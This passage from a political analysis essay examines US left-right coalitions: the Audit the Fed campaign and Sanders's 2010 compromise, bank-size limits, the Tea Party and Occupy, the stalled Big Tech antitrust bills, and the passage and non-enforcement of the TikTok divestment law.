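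In December the House passed the financial reform bill that now contained the audit. No Republican voted for it, not even Paul, who would have had to accept a large expansion of financial regulation to get the audit.

### Bernie Sanders's compromise

In the Senate, Bernie Sanders proposed a similar audit. The Obama administration and the Fed opposed it, and several senators feared that it would let Congress interfere with interest rates. Roll Call's *Senate Adopts Scaled-Back Fed Audit Measure* (2010) reports that Sanders agreed to a narrower version after weeks of negotiation with the Treasury and Chris Dodd, the Democratic chairman of the Banking Committee. This version required the Fed to publish the names of its crisis borrowers by December 1, 2010, and the GAO to audit the Fed's emergency lending once.

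The compromise was stronger than the original in one respect, because it required the GAO to look for conflicts of interest. The Congressional Record's *Restoring American Financial Stability Act of 2010* (2010) records the debate, in which Sanders asked why the head of Goldman Sachs had attended a New York Fed meeting about rescuing the insurer AIG. Goldman later received $13 billion of the rescue money. Sanders also thanked "some of the most progressive" and "some of the most conservative" members of Congress for working together. The Senate adopted the amendment on May 11, 2010, by 96 votes to 0.

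In the same debate, David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, offered Paul's text word for word as a separate amendment. Vitter supported the compromise but said it would not cover anything the Fed did next. To answer fears about interference, he pointed out that Paul's text protected unpublished minutes and delayed the release of records on individual market actions for 180 days. He also read out a 2004 remark in which Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chairman, worried about losing control of "a process that only we fully understand." Sanders voted for Vitter's amendment, but it failed, 37 to 62.

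The compromise was a substitute, like the milder resolutions that drew votes away from the nuclear freeze, but it was binding. It gave Sanders the borrowers' names and an investigation of the bankers' influence, which was most of what the left had asked for. Paul's supporters got less because they objected to the Fed's power over money, which a single review of past loans did not change.

### What the audit disclosed

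The Fed published the names on time. They included foreign banks and industrial companies such as General Electric and Harley-Davidson. The audit followed in July 2011. GAO's *Federal Reserve System* (2011) found that emergency loans had peaked at more than $1 trillion in late 2008. The Fed and its regional banks had also awarded outside firms 103 contracts worth a total of $659 million, most of them without competition. The New York Fed's ethics code did not specifically forbid employees from owning shares in some of the companies it was rescuing.

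Other findings supported the Fed. None of the closed programs had lost money, and borrowers who met the announced requirements had generally received the same terms. The GAO made seven recommendations, and the Fed had carried out six of them by 2021.

Politicians on both sides cited a much bigger number. Sanders said in 2011 that the Fed had provided $16 trillion in secret loans. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican and Ron Paul's son, repeated the figure in *Dr. Rand Paul Forces Senate Vote on "Audit the Fed"* (2023). That total counts every loan, including overnight loans that banks renewed day after day. A bank that borrowed $1 billion overnight and renewed the loan for 100 days would add $100 billion to the total, although it never owed more than $1 billion. Sanders took the audit as proof of "socialism for the rich" and wanted to remove bankers from the Fed's governing boards. Rand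 Paul presented the same lending as an inflationary abuse of the power to create money.

The gains have lasted. The 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reform law also required the Fed to tell Congress who receives any future emergency loan, how much they receive and on what terms. That rule was in force when the Fed again lent on a large scale during the COVID-19 pandemic, and it has survived three changes of party in the White House. On disclosure, the opponents of the bailouts therefore pass both the enactment and survival tests.

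### The fuller audit stalls in the Senate

In July 2012 the House passed Ron Paul's bill for a full audit of the Federal Reserve by 327 to 98, with 89 Democrats and all but one Republican in favor, The Christian Science Monitor reported. The vote was easy to explain. Jim Matheson, a Utah Democrat in a close race, wrote that transparency in government "is always a good thing," quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *House votes 327-98 to require audit of Federal Reserve* (2012). The vote was also safe, because the Senate was unlikely to act. Harry Reid, the Senate's Democratic leader, had once supported an audit but had reportedly changed his mind (The Washington Times, 2012), and the bill never reached the Senate floor. The House passed it again in 2014, by 333 to 92.

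Rand Paul's version of the Audit the Fed bill got a vote in January 2016, after Republicans had taken over the Senate. Senators backed it 53 to 44, short of the 60 votes it needed. PBS's *Senate rejects Rand Paul's 'Audit the Fed' legislation* (2016) reports that Sanders, then running for president, voted for it. Paul had challenged Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat and prominent critic of Wall Street, to support the bill as a test of her commitment. The Hill's *Senate rejects Paul's push to audit the Fed* notes that she voted no. She had said earlier that the bill would encourage Congress to meddle in monetary policy. By November 2023 the proposal had lost its majority, and it failed 46 to 51.

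The audit has since become more of a Republican cause. Senator Rick Scott's *Sens. Rick Scott, Rand Paul Lead Effort to Audit the Fed* (2025) presents a new bill as an answer to the failures of Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair. President Trump was publicly pressing Powell to cut interest rates, so a Democrat who had wanted an audit to expose favors to bankers now had reason to see it as a way for the White House to pressure the Fed.

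### Why breaking up the banks divided them

The Senate considered several amendments in response to the bailouts in May 2010. The first in the table below, described in ProPublica's *Senate Vote 130* (2010), declared that taxpayers should never again have to rescue the financial sector. The others proposed more specific measures, not all of which took effect.

| Proposal | Democrats* | Republicans | Total |
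|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an end to taxpayer bailouts | 57–0 | 39–1 | 96–1 |
| Limit the size of banks | 30–28 | 3–33 | 33–61 |
| Name the Fed's borrowers and audit its crisis lending once | 57–0 | 39–0 | 96–0 |
| Audit the Fed more fully | 7–51 | 30–11 | 37–62 |
| Send failing nonbank financial firms through bankruptcy and forbid bailouts | 1–58 | 41–0 | 42–58 |

*Includes two independents who sat with the Democrats.

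Two Democrats, Sherrod Brown of Ohio and Ted Kaufman of Delaware, proposed the limit on size. It would have barred any bank from holding more than 10 percent of the nation's insured deposits, and capped each bank's other debts at 2 percent of gross domestic product, or roughly $290 billion at the time. American Banker's *Senate Rejects Measure to Cap Size of Banks* estimated that the largest banks would have had to shrink to about the size they were a decade earlier. Brown argued that because investors expected the government to save the biggest banks, those banks could borrow more cheaply than regional ones. Mark Warner, a moderate Democrat from Virginia, replied that risky behavior and links between firms mattered more than size.

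The opponents of "too big to fail" disagreed even about which companies to shrink. The American Prospect called the amendment's supporters a "fascinating coalition" because they included three conservative Republicans. One of them, John Ensign of Nevada, first tried to apply the same limits to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies that the government had taken over in 2008 and that many conservatives blamed for the crisis. The Senate rejected his proposal 59 to 35 after Dodd warned that nearly all new mortgages depended on the two companies.

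Nearly half of Senate Democrats joined Republicans in voting against the limit. Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner and Dodd also opposed it, according to The Nation's *Financial Oligarchy Prevails As 27 Senate Dems Join GOP*. Calhoun (2010), in *Wall Street Reform*, found that Democrats who voted no had received an average of $85,496 from the six largest banks and their employees over six years, compared with $50,241 for those who voted yes. This difference doesn't show that donations decided votes, because banks also give to senators who already agree with them or who represent New York. Reid and Chuck Schumer of New York received nearly the same amount, $170,600 and $170,300, but Reid voted for the limit and Schumer voted against it.

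Republicans preferred the remedy in the last row of the table. They wanted a failing firm to go through bankruptcy like any other, with no authority for the government to step in. Democrats thought Lehman's disorderly bankruptcy had turned a bad year into a panic, so they gave regulators the power to take over a failing firm and wind it down. Republicans called that power a permanent bailout.

The two camps could unite around disclosure but not restructuring. A list of borrowers gave each side evidence for its own account of the crisis without committing either to a remedy, while a restructuring plan had to give regulators more power or less. The fuller audit was also a form of disclosure, but it ran into a similar problem because many Democrats thought it would shift power over interest rates from the Fed to Congress. Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, both want to stop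 superintelligence but face a comparable difficulty over China.

Politicians from the left and right later came closer to a common remedy, but they never won enough support in Congress to pass one. In 2013 the Senate voted 99 to 0 for a nonbinding amendment by Brown and Vitter against subsidies for the largest banks. The two senators then wrote a bill that would have let those banks stay big if shareholders' money funded at least 15 percent of their assets, so that owners rather than taxpayers would absorb losses. The bill never reached the floor. In 2016 both party platforms called for restoring some form of the Glass-Steagall Act, a 1933 law that had separated ordinary banks from investment banks. Trump's Treasury secretary rejected a separation the next year, and Congress did not restore the law.

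### The Tea Party and Occupy Wall Street

Two protest movements grew out of the same anger. The conservative Tea Party began in February 2009, after Rick Santelli, a commentator on the business channel CNBC, called for a "tea party" in Chicago. He was attacking President Obama's plan to help homeowners who could not pay their mortgages, rather than the bank rescue. Occupy Wall Street began in September 2011, when protesters set up camp in a park near the New York Stock Exchange and called themselves "the 99 percent."

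Theda Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson interviewed Tea Party activists and attended local meetings in Massachusetts, Virginia and Arizona for *The Tea Party and the Remaking of Republican Conservatism* (2012). Most of the activists they met were older, white, middle-class conservatives, and national surveys gave a similar picture of Tea Party supporters. The activists defended Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health programs for older Americans, because they felt they had earned those benefits. They objected to government spending on people they considered freeloaders, a group in which they often included unauthorized immigrants and some young people. Interviews in three states can't establish how common each view was.

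Occupy never adopted an official list of demands. Its New York assembly issued a declaration accusing corporations of taking bailouts "with impunity" and seizing homes through illegal foreclosures. Many participants wanted debt relief, higher taxes on the rich and less corporate money in politics.

The two movements would have treated a family behind on its mortgage differently. Santelli and many Tea Party supporters thought such a family was asking for its own bailout. Occupy activists saw it as a victim of the banks, and some later moved into foreclosed houses to prevent evictions. Both movements could condemn the $700 billion bailout, but any decision about whether to help the people hurt by the crisis would have offended one of them.

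Some organizers did look for common ground. In September 2011 the liberal law professor Lawrence Lessig and Mark Meckler, a co-founder of Tea Party Patriots, hosted a conference at Harvard about calling a convention to amend the Constitution. Lessig wanted to reduce the influence of money on elections, while Meckler wanted to limit the federal government. Both supported a convention but left open which amendments it should propose.

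### Did the Republican Party capture the Tea Party?

The Tea Party had few Democrats to lose, so partisan capture in the strict sense hardly applies to its membership. But opposition to bailouts had supporters in both parties. If Republican leaders captured that cause, the evidence should show that they kept the slogan without changing how they treated banks. If the Tea Party changed the Republican Party instead, the evidence should show that Republicans suffered politically for supporting bailouts and then acted differently in office.

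Republicans did suffer politically for the bailout. In May 2010 Senator Bob Bennett of Utah, who had voted for it, lost his party's nomination at a state convention where opponents chanted "TARP," the program's initials. Newly elected conservatives then pushed their leaders into confrontations over the national debt and Obama's health law. Over the objections of big business, they also shut down new lending by the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that helps foreign customers buy American goods, but a bipartisan majority revived it within months.

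The party's policy on Wall Street changed much less. In 2017 House Republicans passed a bill to loosen many financial rules and abolish the government's power to wind down failing financial firms. Their position on that power had been similar in 2010. The next year Trump signed a law, with some Democratic support, that freed many midsize banks from the strictest supervision. Part of the explanation is that the Tea Party, as Skocpol and Williamson describe it, combined local activists and conservative media with well-funded national groups such as FreedomWorks, which already wanted less regulation. The movement made Republicans more hostile to spending and compromise, but its anger at the banks ended up supporting the deregulation that the party already favored.

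Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, and the government guaranteed all its deposits, even those above the insurance limit. Sanders blamed the 2018 law, while several Republicans blamed inflation or the bank's attention to diversity. Yet that month Warren and Rick Scott, who had disagreed about auditing the Fed, proposed an inspector general for the Fed, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Sanders also still works with conservatives on disclosure. In July 2026 he and Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had co-sponsored Vitter's amendment in 2010, reintroduced a bill to make the Pentagon pass an audit (Grassley, *Grassley, Sanders Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Audit the Pentagon*, 2026).

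## Why the main Big Tech antitrust bills never reached a floor vote

Unlike the opponents of the bank bailouts, the left-right alliance against the biggest technology companies agreed on a common remedy. Congressional committees had approved its main bills by early 2022, but neither chamber ever voted on them.

The bills' failure looks like a case of agenda control. Agenda control explains a bill's failure only if enough members were willing to pass it and the leaders declined to call a vote. The leaders clearly declined, but it is harder to establish that the bills had enough support, because members never voted on them on the floor.

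### An inquiry with three reports

In June 2019 the House Judiciary Committee began a bipartisan investigation of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. Its antitrust subcommittee, led by the Rhode Island Democrat David Cicilline, collected nearly 1.3 million documents and questioned the four chief executives for almost six hours. In *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets* (2020), the committee's Democratic staff concluded that each company controlled a channel that other businesses needed to reach their customers, and had used that position to favor its own products and to buy, copy or cut off rivals.

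No Republican signed the report. Ken Buck, a conservative from Colorado, came closest. He told Axios that he agreed with "about 330 pages" of it, or nearly three-quarters (*House tech antitrust probe set to reach three separate conclusions*, 2020). In *The Third Way* (2020), Buck called many of the report's findings "undeniable" and supported more money for antitrust agencies, tougher merger standards and a right for users to move their data between platforms. He rejected a proposal to separate the companies' platforms from their other businesses, which he compared to the Glass-Steagall Act. He also said Republicans would not support a rule of equal treatment modeled on President Obama's net neutrality policy.

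Jim Jordan of Ohio, the committee's senior Republican, published a third report. It accused the platforms of bias against conservatives and proposed weakening Section 230, the law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what they remove or leave up. Buck made the same accusation but blamed monopoly. He reasoned that no single company could silence conservatives if they had other places to go. That gave Buck a reason to strengthen the antitrust agencies, while Jordan could attack the companies without giving those agencies any new power.

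Within a year, Buck was working with Cicilline on a bill that required something close to equal treatment. It relied on antitrust lawsuits rather than a regulator like the Federal Communications Commission, which may have made it easier for a conservative to accept. Republican James Sensenbrenner's 2006 net neutrality bill had taken the same approach.

### What the two main bills would have banned

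The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped the largest platforms from favoring their own products in ways that "materially harm competition." For example, if a small seller's battery ranked first on Amazon based on price, customer ratings and delivery time, Amazon could not have moved its own battery above it if doing so caused such harm. According to Buck, about 850,000 sellers relied on Amazon's marketplace for all their income, so the order of search results could decide whether a business survived.

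Favoritism is harder to prove when Amazon's battery really is the cheapest and best rated. The Congressional Research Service's *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2022) explains that proving it may require a neutral standard for judging the platform's conduct, which the bill did not supply. Critics also objected that "materially harm competition" had no settled meaning in antitrust law. Supporters had chosen new wording because they thought courts had made the existing legal tests too hard to satisfy. Under a May 2022 draft, a company that broke the rules could have owed up to 10 percent of its US revenue for the period of the violation.

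The narrower Open App Markets Act would have stopped Apple and Google from making app developers use their app stores' payment systems. Buck gives the example of Spotify, which charged $12.99 a month to customers who subscribed through an Apple device. Apple took 30 percent, or $3.90, leaving Spotify with $9.09. Apple's competing music service cost $9.99, and Apple paid no commission on it. Under the bill, Spotify could have taken the payment itself.

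### Support and opposition in both parties

The House Judiciary Committee approved six antitrust bills in June 2021, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the two main bills in early 2022. Clifford Chance's *House Judiciary Committee Passes Six Antitrust Bills Targeting Tech Platforms* (2021) gives the House committee's vote totals.

| Committee vote | Yes–no | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| House, June 2021: raise fees for reviewing large mergers | 29–12 | 5 in favor |
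| House, June 2021: let states choose the court for antitrust suits | 34–7 | At least 9 in favor |
| House, June 2021: ban favoring a platform's own products | 24–20 | Some on each side |
| House, June 2021: separate platforms from their other businesses | 21–20 | 2 in favor |
| Senate, January 2022: ban favoring a platform's own products | 16–6 | 5 in favor, 6 against |
| Senate, February 2022: open up app stores | 20–2 | At least 9 in favor |

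Four House Democrats, three of them from California, voted against the bill to separate the platforms from their other businesses, according to Competition Policy International's *US lawmakers advance break up antitrust bill*. The bill would have failed without the votes of Buck and Matt Gaetz, a populist Republican from Florida. After the votes, three California Democrats and two California Republicans said in a joint statement that the bills were "not close to ready" for the floor. They asked, among other things, why the bills seemed to cover only four companies and no foreign ones.

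Republicans also argued with one another. Gaetz opposed a Republican amendment that would have left a term for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to define. Jordan replied that Gaetz was already supporting bills full of undefined terms and would "give all that power to Lina Khan," according to the House Judiciary Committee (2021) transcript. Khan had been a lawyer on the Democratic staff that ran the investigation, and President Biden had just put her in charge of the FTC.

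The companies fought the bills hard. Amazon and Meta (formerly Facebook) each spent roughly $20 million on federal lobbying in 2021, across all issues. Industry groups spent tens of millions more on advertisements against the bills. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) warned senators that it would count votes on the bill in its scorecard of members of Congress. Smaller tech firms that competed with the platforms lobbied for the bills.

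### Republicans and Democrats read one clause in opposite ways

The Senate version of the American Innovation and Choice Online Act also barred a platform from discriminating among similar businesses when it enforced its terms of service. This raised a question about how the bill would affect content moderation, the removal or demotion of posts, accounts and apps that break a platform's rules. In January 2021, for example, Apple and Google removed Parler, a social network popular with conservatives, from their app stores because it left violent threats online.

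Only federal agencies and state attorneys general could have enforced the bill, so Parler could not have sued under it. But Parler might have asked a sympathetic attorney general to sue, on the grounds that the app stores were stricter with it than with Twitter.

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, supported the bill partly for this reason. According to Techdirt's *Senators Ask Amy Klobuchar To Fix The Content Moderation Loophole*, Cruz said it would "unleash the trial lawyers." Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, feared the same effect and told the Senate committee that the bill might hamper efforts against hate speech and misinformation. Many legal commentators thought both senators were wrong, because a court was unlikely to find that removing an app or a post had harmed competition.

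The House committee could have settled the question earlier by adopting an amendment from Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, that explicitly protected content moderation. Cicilline and Gaetz both voted against it. Cicilline thought the protection was unnecessary because the bill didn't affect moderation, while Gaetz thought platforms would use it to discriminate against conservatives. The amendment failed, and both men could keep supporting the bill while expecting different things from it.

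In June 2022 four Democratic senators who supported the bill's aim asked Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, the Senate sponsor, to add a similar protection. Cicilline (2022) wrote back the next day to reassure them. Klobuchar risked losing Democrats if she left the protection out, but adding it would have removed one of the reasons Republicans like Cruz had to vote yes.

Democrats and their allies held 50 Senate seats, so Klobuchar needed at least 10 Republicans to reach the 60 votes that would end debate. If the four Democrats who had written to her voted no, she would need 14. Six Republicans had cosponsored the bill and Cruz had voted for it in committee, so seven were publicly in favor.

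Republicans and Democrats who supported the tech bill wanted opposite results from the same clause, so any attempt to clarify it would disappoint one side. Conservatives and liberals in the coalition for criminal justice reform also had different reasons for their support, but they avoided this problem because both could welcome a lower prison population.

### The vote that Schumer did not call

By custom, only the majority leader moves to bring a bill to the Senate floor. A contested bill can take a week or more, because senators may have to vote to end debate twice, once on taking up the bill and once on the bill itself, with up to 30 hours of further debate each time. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, had promised a vote by early summer of 2022. Axios' *Congress' push to regulate Big Tech is fizzling out* (2022) reports that Schumer wanted 60 supporters first and that The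 Washington Post had counted fewer. Democrats also wanted the floor time for other bills, including a large tax and spending package.

In August Schumer's office said he still planned to hold a vote, which the Tech Oversight Project celebrated in *Schumer's office says he plans to hold vote on tech antitrust bill* (2022). Schumer never held the vote, and the bill expired with that Congress in January 2023. The House bill did not get a floor vote either. The committee approved it in June 2021 but did not formally send it to the full House until December 21, 2022, according to Plural Policy's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act*. That left almost no time to debate it.

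Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who cosponsored the bill, told Newsweek that Schumer lacked the votes and also "doesn't want to have the vote on it." Even a leader who has the votes may avoid a bill that divides the party or puts its members' reelection at risk. The Congressional Progressive Caucus tried to ease the electoral worry by sending Schumer polls from Arizona, Georgia, Nevada and New Hampshire in which 76 to 80 percent of voters supported the legislation. Each of those states had a Democratic senator running for reelection that fall.

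### Whether the votes existed

The Post's count was not conclusive, because senators' public positions can overstate or understate support for a bill. Senators who expect no vote can promise their support without facing the consequences. But those who would vote yes have little reason to say so early, because that would attract months of lobbying and advertisements.

The evidence is better for the House, which voted 242 to 184 in September 2022 for a package that included the merger-fee and state-court measures, with 39 Republicans in favor and 16 Democrats against. The bill against favoring a platform's own products could have lost 24 of those supporters and still had 218 votes, a majority of the full House. It would surely have lost some, since it had drawn 20 no votes in committee, compared with 12 for the fee measure. A House majority for the bill was likely but not certain.

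The bill probably had a simple majority in the Senate too, but the evidence that it had 60 votes is much weaker. Klobuchar would have needed at least three more Republicans and every Democrat, including several who had asked for changes. Don't Break What Works (2022), an industry campaign with an obvious interest in the answer, cited a Bloomberg report that Schumer did not think the votes were there. The lack of a floor vote is therefore good evidence that leaders can block a vote on a bill with majority support, but it doesn't show that they stopped a bill that would have become law.

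Even a losing vote could have helped the coalition. The Amash amendment lost, but the vote showed its supporters which 205 members were on their side and which ones they still had to persuade. The tech coalition never got a floor vote, so it had no such list, and voters could not hold undecided senators to a position they had never taken.

### The measures that passed, and Buck's replacement

Congress put the fee and state-court measures into a large spending law in December 2022. The law raised the fee for government review of the biggest mergers from $280,000 to $2.25 million and lowered it for many small ones. It also let states keep their antitrust suits in the courts where they filed them. Texas soon used this provision to bring its case against Google's advertising business back from New York.

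Both measures strengthened enforcement of existing law without setting new rules for what platforms may do, so members did not have to agree on content moderation or the meaning of new legal terms. Both became law and have survived the return of a Republican president, but the coalition's larger demand has not been enacted.

Republicans won control of the House that November, and Jordan became chairman of the Judiciary Committee. Two years earlier, 25 conservative activists had asked Jordan to make Buck the senior Republican on the antitrust subcommittee (The Washington Times, 2020), and Buck had gotten the post. In January 2023, Jordan passed him over and made Thomas Massie, a Kentucky libertarian who opposed the tech bills, the subcommittee's chairman. Republicans still accused the platforms of censorship, but Buck, who wanted to respond with antitrust law, no longer had any control over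 the agenda. Klobuchar reintroduced her bill that year, but the Senate Judiciary Committee, still under Democratic control, did not take it up.

### Enforcement under Biden and Trump

The alliance could also work through officials who enforce existing antitrust laws, since they can sue a company without a floor vote. The clearest example was Khan, whom the Senate confirmed to the FTC in June 2021 by 69 to 28, with 21 Republicans in favor. Hawley and Gaetz praised her work, and reporters called her Republican admirers "Khanservatives." JD Vance, then a senator from Ohio, said in 2024 that she was one of the few people in Biden's administration doing a good job.

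In January 2025, President Trump replaced Khan as chair with Andrew Ferguson, a Republican already on the commission. Ferguson kept the strict merger guidelines that Khan had helped write, but opened an inquiry into censorship by tech platforms. In March, Trump fired the commission's two Democrats, leaving only Republicans at an agency designed to have members of both parties.

Trump chose Gail Slater, a former adviser to Vance, to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, and the Senate confirmed her by 78 to 19. In her first major speech, according to Proskauer, she made a conservative case for strong enforcement against corporate "Goliaths." In July 2025 the department fired two of her deputies after a dispute over a merger settlement, and in February 2026, after she had been in the job for 11 months, the White House asked for her resignation, according to Bloomberg Government's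 *DOJ Antitrust Boss Quit as White House Sought Ouster*.

Semafor's *US government's antitrust chief ousted* (2026) attributes Slater's departure to a series of disputes she lost with senior officials who wanted lighter enforcement. Personal friction also contributed. CBS News reports that she had angered Attorney General Pam Bondi by traveling to a conference in Paris without following the department's rules. Elizabeth Warren defended Slater and said that her removal "looks like corruption." Slater needed the president's support to keep her job, even though support from both parties had helped her get it.

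### What the courts decided

The lawsuits continued after the officials who filed them left office. Trump's first administration sued Google over its search engine in October 2020, Biden's administration took the case to trial, and Trump's second administration argued in court over the penalty. In August 2024, a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly by paying companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default. A second judge ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized parts of the online advertising market.

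The win did not lead to the breakup that some in the alliance wanted. In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He instead barred exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. The ruling did not ban platforms in general from favoring their own products, so it did not replace the bill.

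The FTC's case against Meta, also filed under Trump in 2020, sought to make the company sell Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled against the agency, finding that it had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly, given competition from YouTube and TikTok. The market had changed during the five years the case took. Supporters of new legislation had long argued that antitrust suits were too slow for this industry.

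### The bill returns in 2026

Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who cosponsored Klobuchar's bill, now chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. In June 2026 he and Klobuchar introduced a new version. Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026) reports that the new bill would apply to companies with at least $175 billion in average annual revenue whose platforms reach at least 34 percent of Americans over age 12. Four of the six Republicans who voted against the earlier bill in 2022 were still on the committee.

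The sponsors still give different reasons. Grassley accuses the companies of "censorship, favoritism or discrimination," while Klobuchar talks about monopoly and small businesses. More than 30 groups told the committee in a letter that the bill singles out a few companies without requiring proof of market power, and that the cases against Google show existing law can work. Reason's *This bipartisan Senate bill would make your Google search results less useful* (2026) adds that regulating search results makes little sense while AI is transforming the search business.

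Grassley can schedule a committee vote, which no Republican sponsor of the bill could do in 2022. The majority leader still decides whether the full Senate votes, and the bill will expire in January 2027 if Congress has not passed it.

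## How the TikTok divestment law passed and then went unenforced

The main antitrust bills never got a floor vote, but a bill against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, became law in the spring of 2024, seven weeks after it was introduced. The law gave the app's owner, ByteDance, until January 19, 2025 to sell it. On January 20, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law. This is an executive reversal, in which a coalition wins a binding rule and a president suspends it without asking Congress to repeal it.

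### What the law required

TikTok had about 170 million American users. Chinese law obliges companies to help the country's intelligence services, so members of Congress feared that Beijing could demand data on those users from ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, or change what the app showed them. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2024) cites reports that ByteDance employees had used the app's data to track journalists. Much of its evidence on propaganda consists of officials' warnings about what China could do.

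ByteDance had offered an alternative called Project Texas, under which another company would store Americans' data in the United States. The committee objected that the source code and the recommendation algorithm, which picks each user's videos, would stay in China, and that engineers there would still need American data to update them.

The law (U.S. Congress, *118th Congress Public Law 50*) makes it illegal to offer or update the app through an American app store, or to host it on servers for American users. It exempts individual users from enforcement and directly targets companies such as Apple, Google and Oracle. These companies could lose a great deal in American courts, and TikTok couldn't keep reaching new users or fixing its software for long without them.

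A company that broke the law could owe up to $5,000 for each user it had helped reach the app, or up to $850 billion for all 170 million users. The president could postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, but only after certifying to Congress that a sale was well advanced and that binding agreements were in place.

The sale also had to meet two conditions. First, it had to end Chinese control of the app, which meant, among other requirements, that Chinese owners together had to hold less than 20 percent. Second, it had to rule out "any operational relationship" between the American business and ByteDance, including cooperation on running the algorithm. Under the law, the president decided whether a sale met these conditions.

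### Two lopsided votes in the House

The House first passed the bill on March 13, 2024, by 352 votes to 65. Republicans favored it 197 to 15 and Democrats 155 to 50, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of March 13, 2024* (2024). Speaker Mike Johnson and former Democratic Speaker Nancy Pelosi both voted yes. So did Ken Buck and Jim Jordan, who had disagreed about how to restrain American tech companies. The coalition included most of both wings, but also the center and most party leaders, so it was broader than a left-right coalition as defined here.

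The opposition looked more like the alliance behind the Amash amendment. The Congressional Record's *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2024) lists no votes from Thomas Massie, Matt Gaetz and Marjorie Taylor Greene on the right, and from Pramila Jayapal, Ro Khanna and Greg Casar on the left. Casar has since written a superintelligence bill with Bernie Sanders.

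Several opponents shared the privacy concerns but wanted a law that covered every company. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, promoted a bill he had sponsored with Jayapal that would stop the government from buying Americans' data without a warrant. Robert Garcia, a California Democrat, objected to singling out one platform. Dan Bishop, a North Carolina Republican, cited a 1965 Supreme Court ruling that Americans have a right to receive foreign propaganda.

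Others distrusted the power the bill gave to presidents. Massie pointed out that the government would enforce the law by suing American companies, and he wanted a sunset clause. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, refused to sign "a blank check to some future President." Greene asked who would end up buying the app. They mostly worried that a president would use the law too aggressively, and members said little during the debate about the possibility that a president might not use it at all.

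Mark Warner and Marco Rubio, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, endorsed the bill, but it was unclear whether it had 60 votes in the Senate, according to ABC News' *House passes bill that would ban TikTok*. To get it through, House leaders tied a new version to military aid in April. This version gave ByteDance 270 days to sell instead of 180, plus the possible extension.

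On April 20, 2024, the House voted 360 to 58 for a bill that included the TikTok divestment requirement, restricted data brokers and let the government seize Russian assets (Fortune, 2024). The House then combined that bill with others providing foreign aid. Nearly two-thirds of the aid was for Ukraine, according to figures in *House approves $95 billion in aid to Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan* (Peller, Hutzler and El-Bawab, 2024). The Senate passed the package 79 to 18, and President Biden signed it on April 24.

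Putting the TikTok provisions in a larger package got them past the agenda control that had stopped the antitrust bills. But senators never voted on TikTok alone, so the 79 yes votes are weak evidence of how many would have defended those provisions later.

TikTok sued, arguing that the law violated the free speech rights of the company and its users. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on January 17, 2025. The justices relied on the government's interest in keeping Americans' data from China and did not need to decide whether the fear of propaganda would have been enough.

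### How Trump changed sides

Trump had tried to ban TikTok in August 2020, when he ordered a halt to business with the app unless ByteDance sold it within 45 days. Two federal courts blocked the ban, in part because the emergency powers he had used don't cover the exchange of information. Biden revoked the order in 2021. The 2024 law provided the legal authority that Trump had lacked.

By then Trump no longer wanted a ban. Days before the House vote in March 2024, he said that getting rid of TikTok would help Facebook, which he called an enemy of the people. Daily Kos' *House Republicans defy Trump to take down TikTok* reports that 197 Republicans supported the bill even though Trump was the party's likely nominee.

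Trump may have changed his mind for several reasons. He had recently met Jeff Yass, a major Republican donor whose firm owned a large stake in ByteDance, though he said Yass had not mentioned TikTok. Trump joined the app that June, gained millions of followers and later credited it with helping him win young voters. The public evidence doesn't show which reason mattered most.

After the Supreme Court ruling, Biden's White House said it would leave enforcement to Trump. TikTok shut itself down in the United States on the night of January 18 and came back the next day, after Trump promised to protect the companies that served it. His order of January 20 suspended enforcement for 75 days. He renewed it in April, June and twice in September, and the last order ran until January 23, 2026. Together the orders suspended enforcement for a year, four times as long as the one extension the law allowed.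 That extension required a certification to Congress, which Trump never made.

### Letters promising no liability

Trump's orders not to enforce the law were not enough to reassure Apple and Google, which kept TikTok out of their app stores until February 13, 2025. The government generally has five years to sue for civil penalties, so a company that served TikTok in 2025 could still face a lawsuit after Trump leaves office.

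The January order therefore directed the attorney general to send each company a letter "stating that there has been no violation of the statute," according to MuckRock's *Attorney General Letters Implementing Executive Order 14166 Application of PAFACA Act*. A Google shareholder later obtained the letters by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Lawfare lists ten recipients, including Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In its letter to Apple, the Department of Justice wrote that the company "has committed no violation of the Act" and that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against it. Heise's *US TikTok ban* reports that the department also promised to resist lawsuits by others.

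Attorney General Pam Bondi justified not enforcing the law by writing that the ban would interfere with the president's "constitutional duties" in national security and foreign affairs, according to the ABA Journal's *AG Bondi cited this justification for Trump's power to ignore TikTok ban*. Presidents often decline to enforce a law against particular people, usually because prosecutors have limited time and money. Bondi's letters went further by declaring it legal to openly do what the law prohibited. An analysis in Lawfare calls the letters' claims "astonishing in their breadth." A later attorney general might argue that the letters aren't binding, but a company deciding whether to host TikTok in 2025 had little reason to worry about that.

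### What ByteDance sold and what it kept

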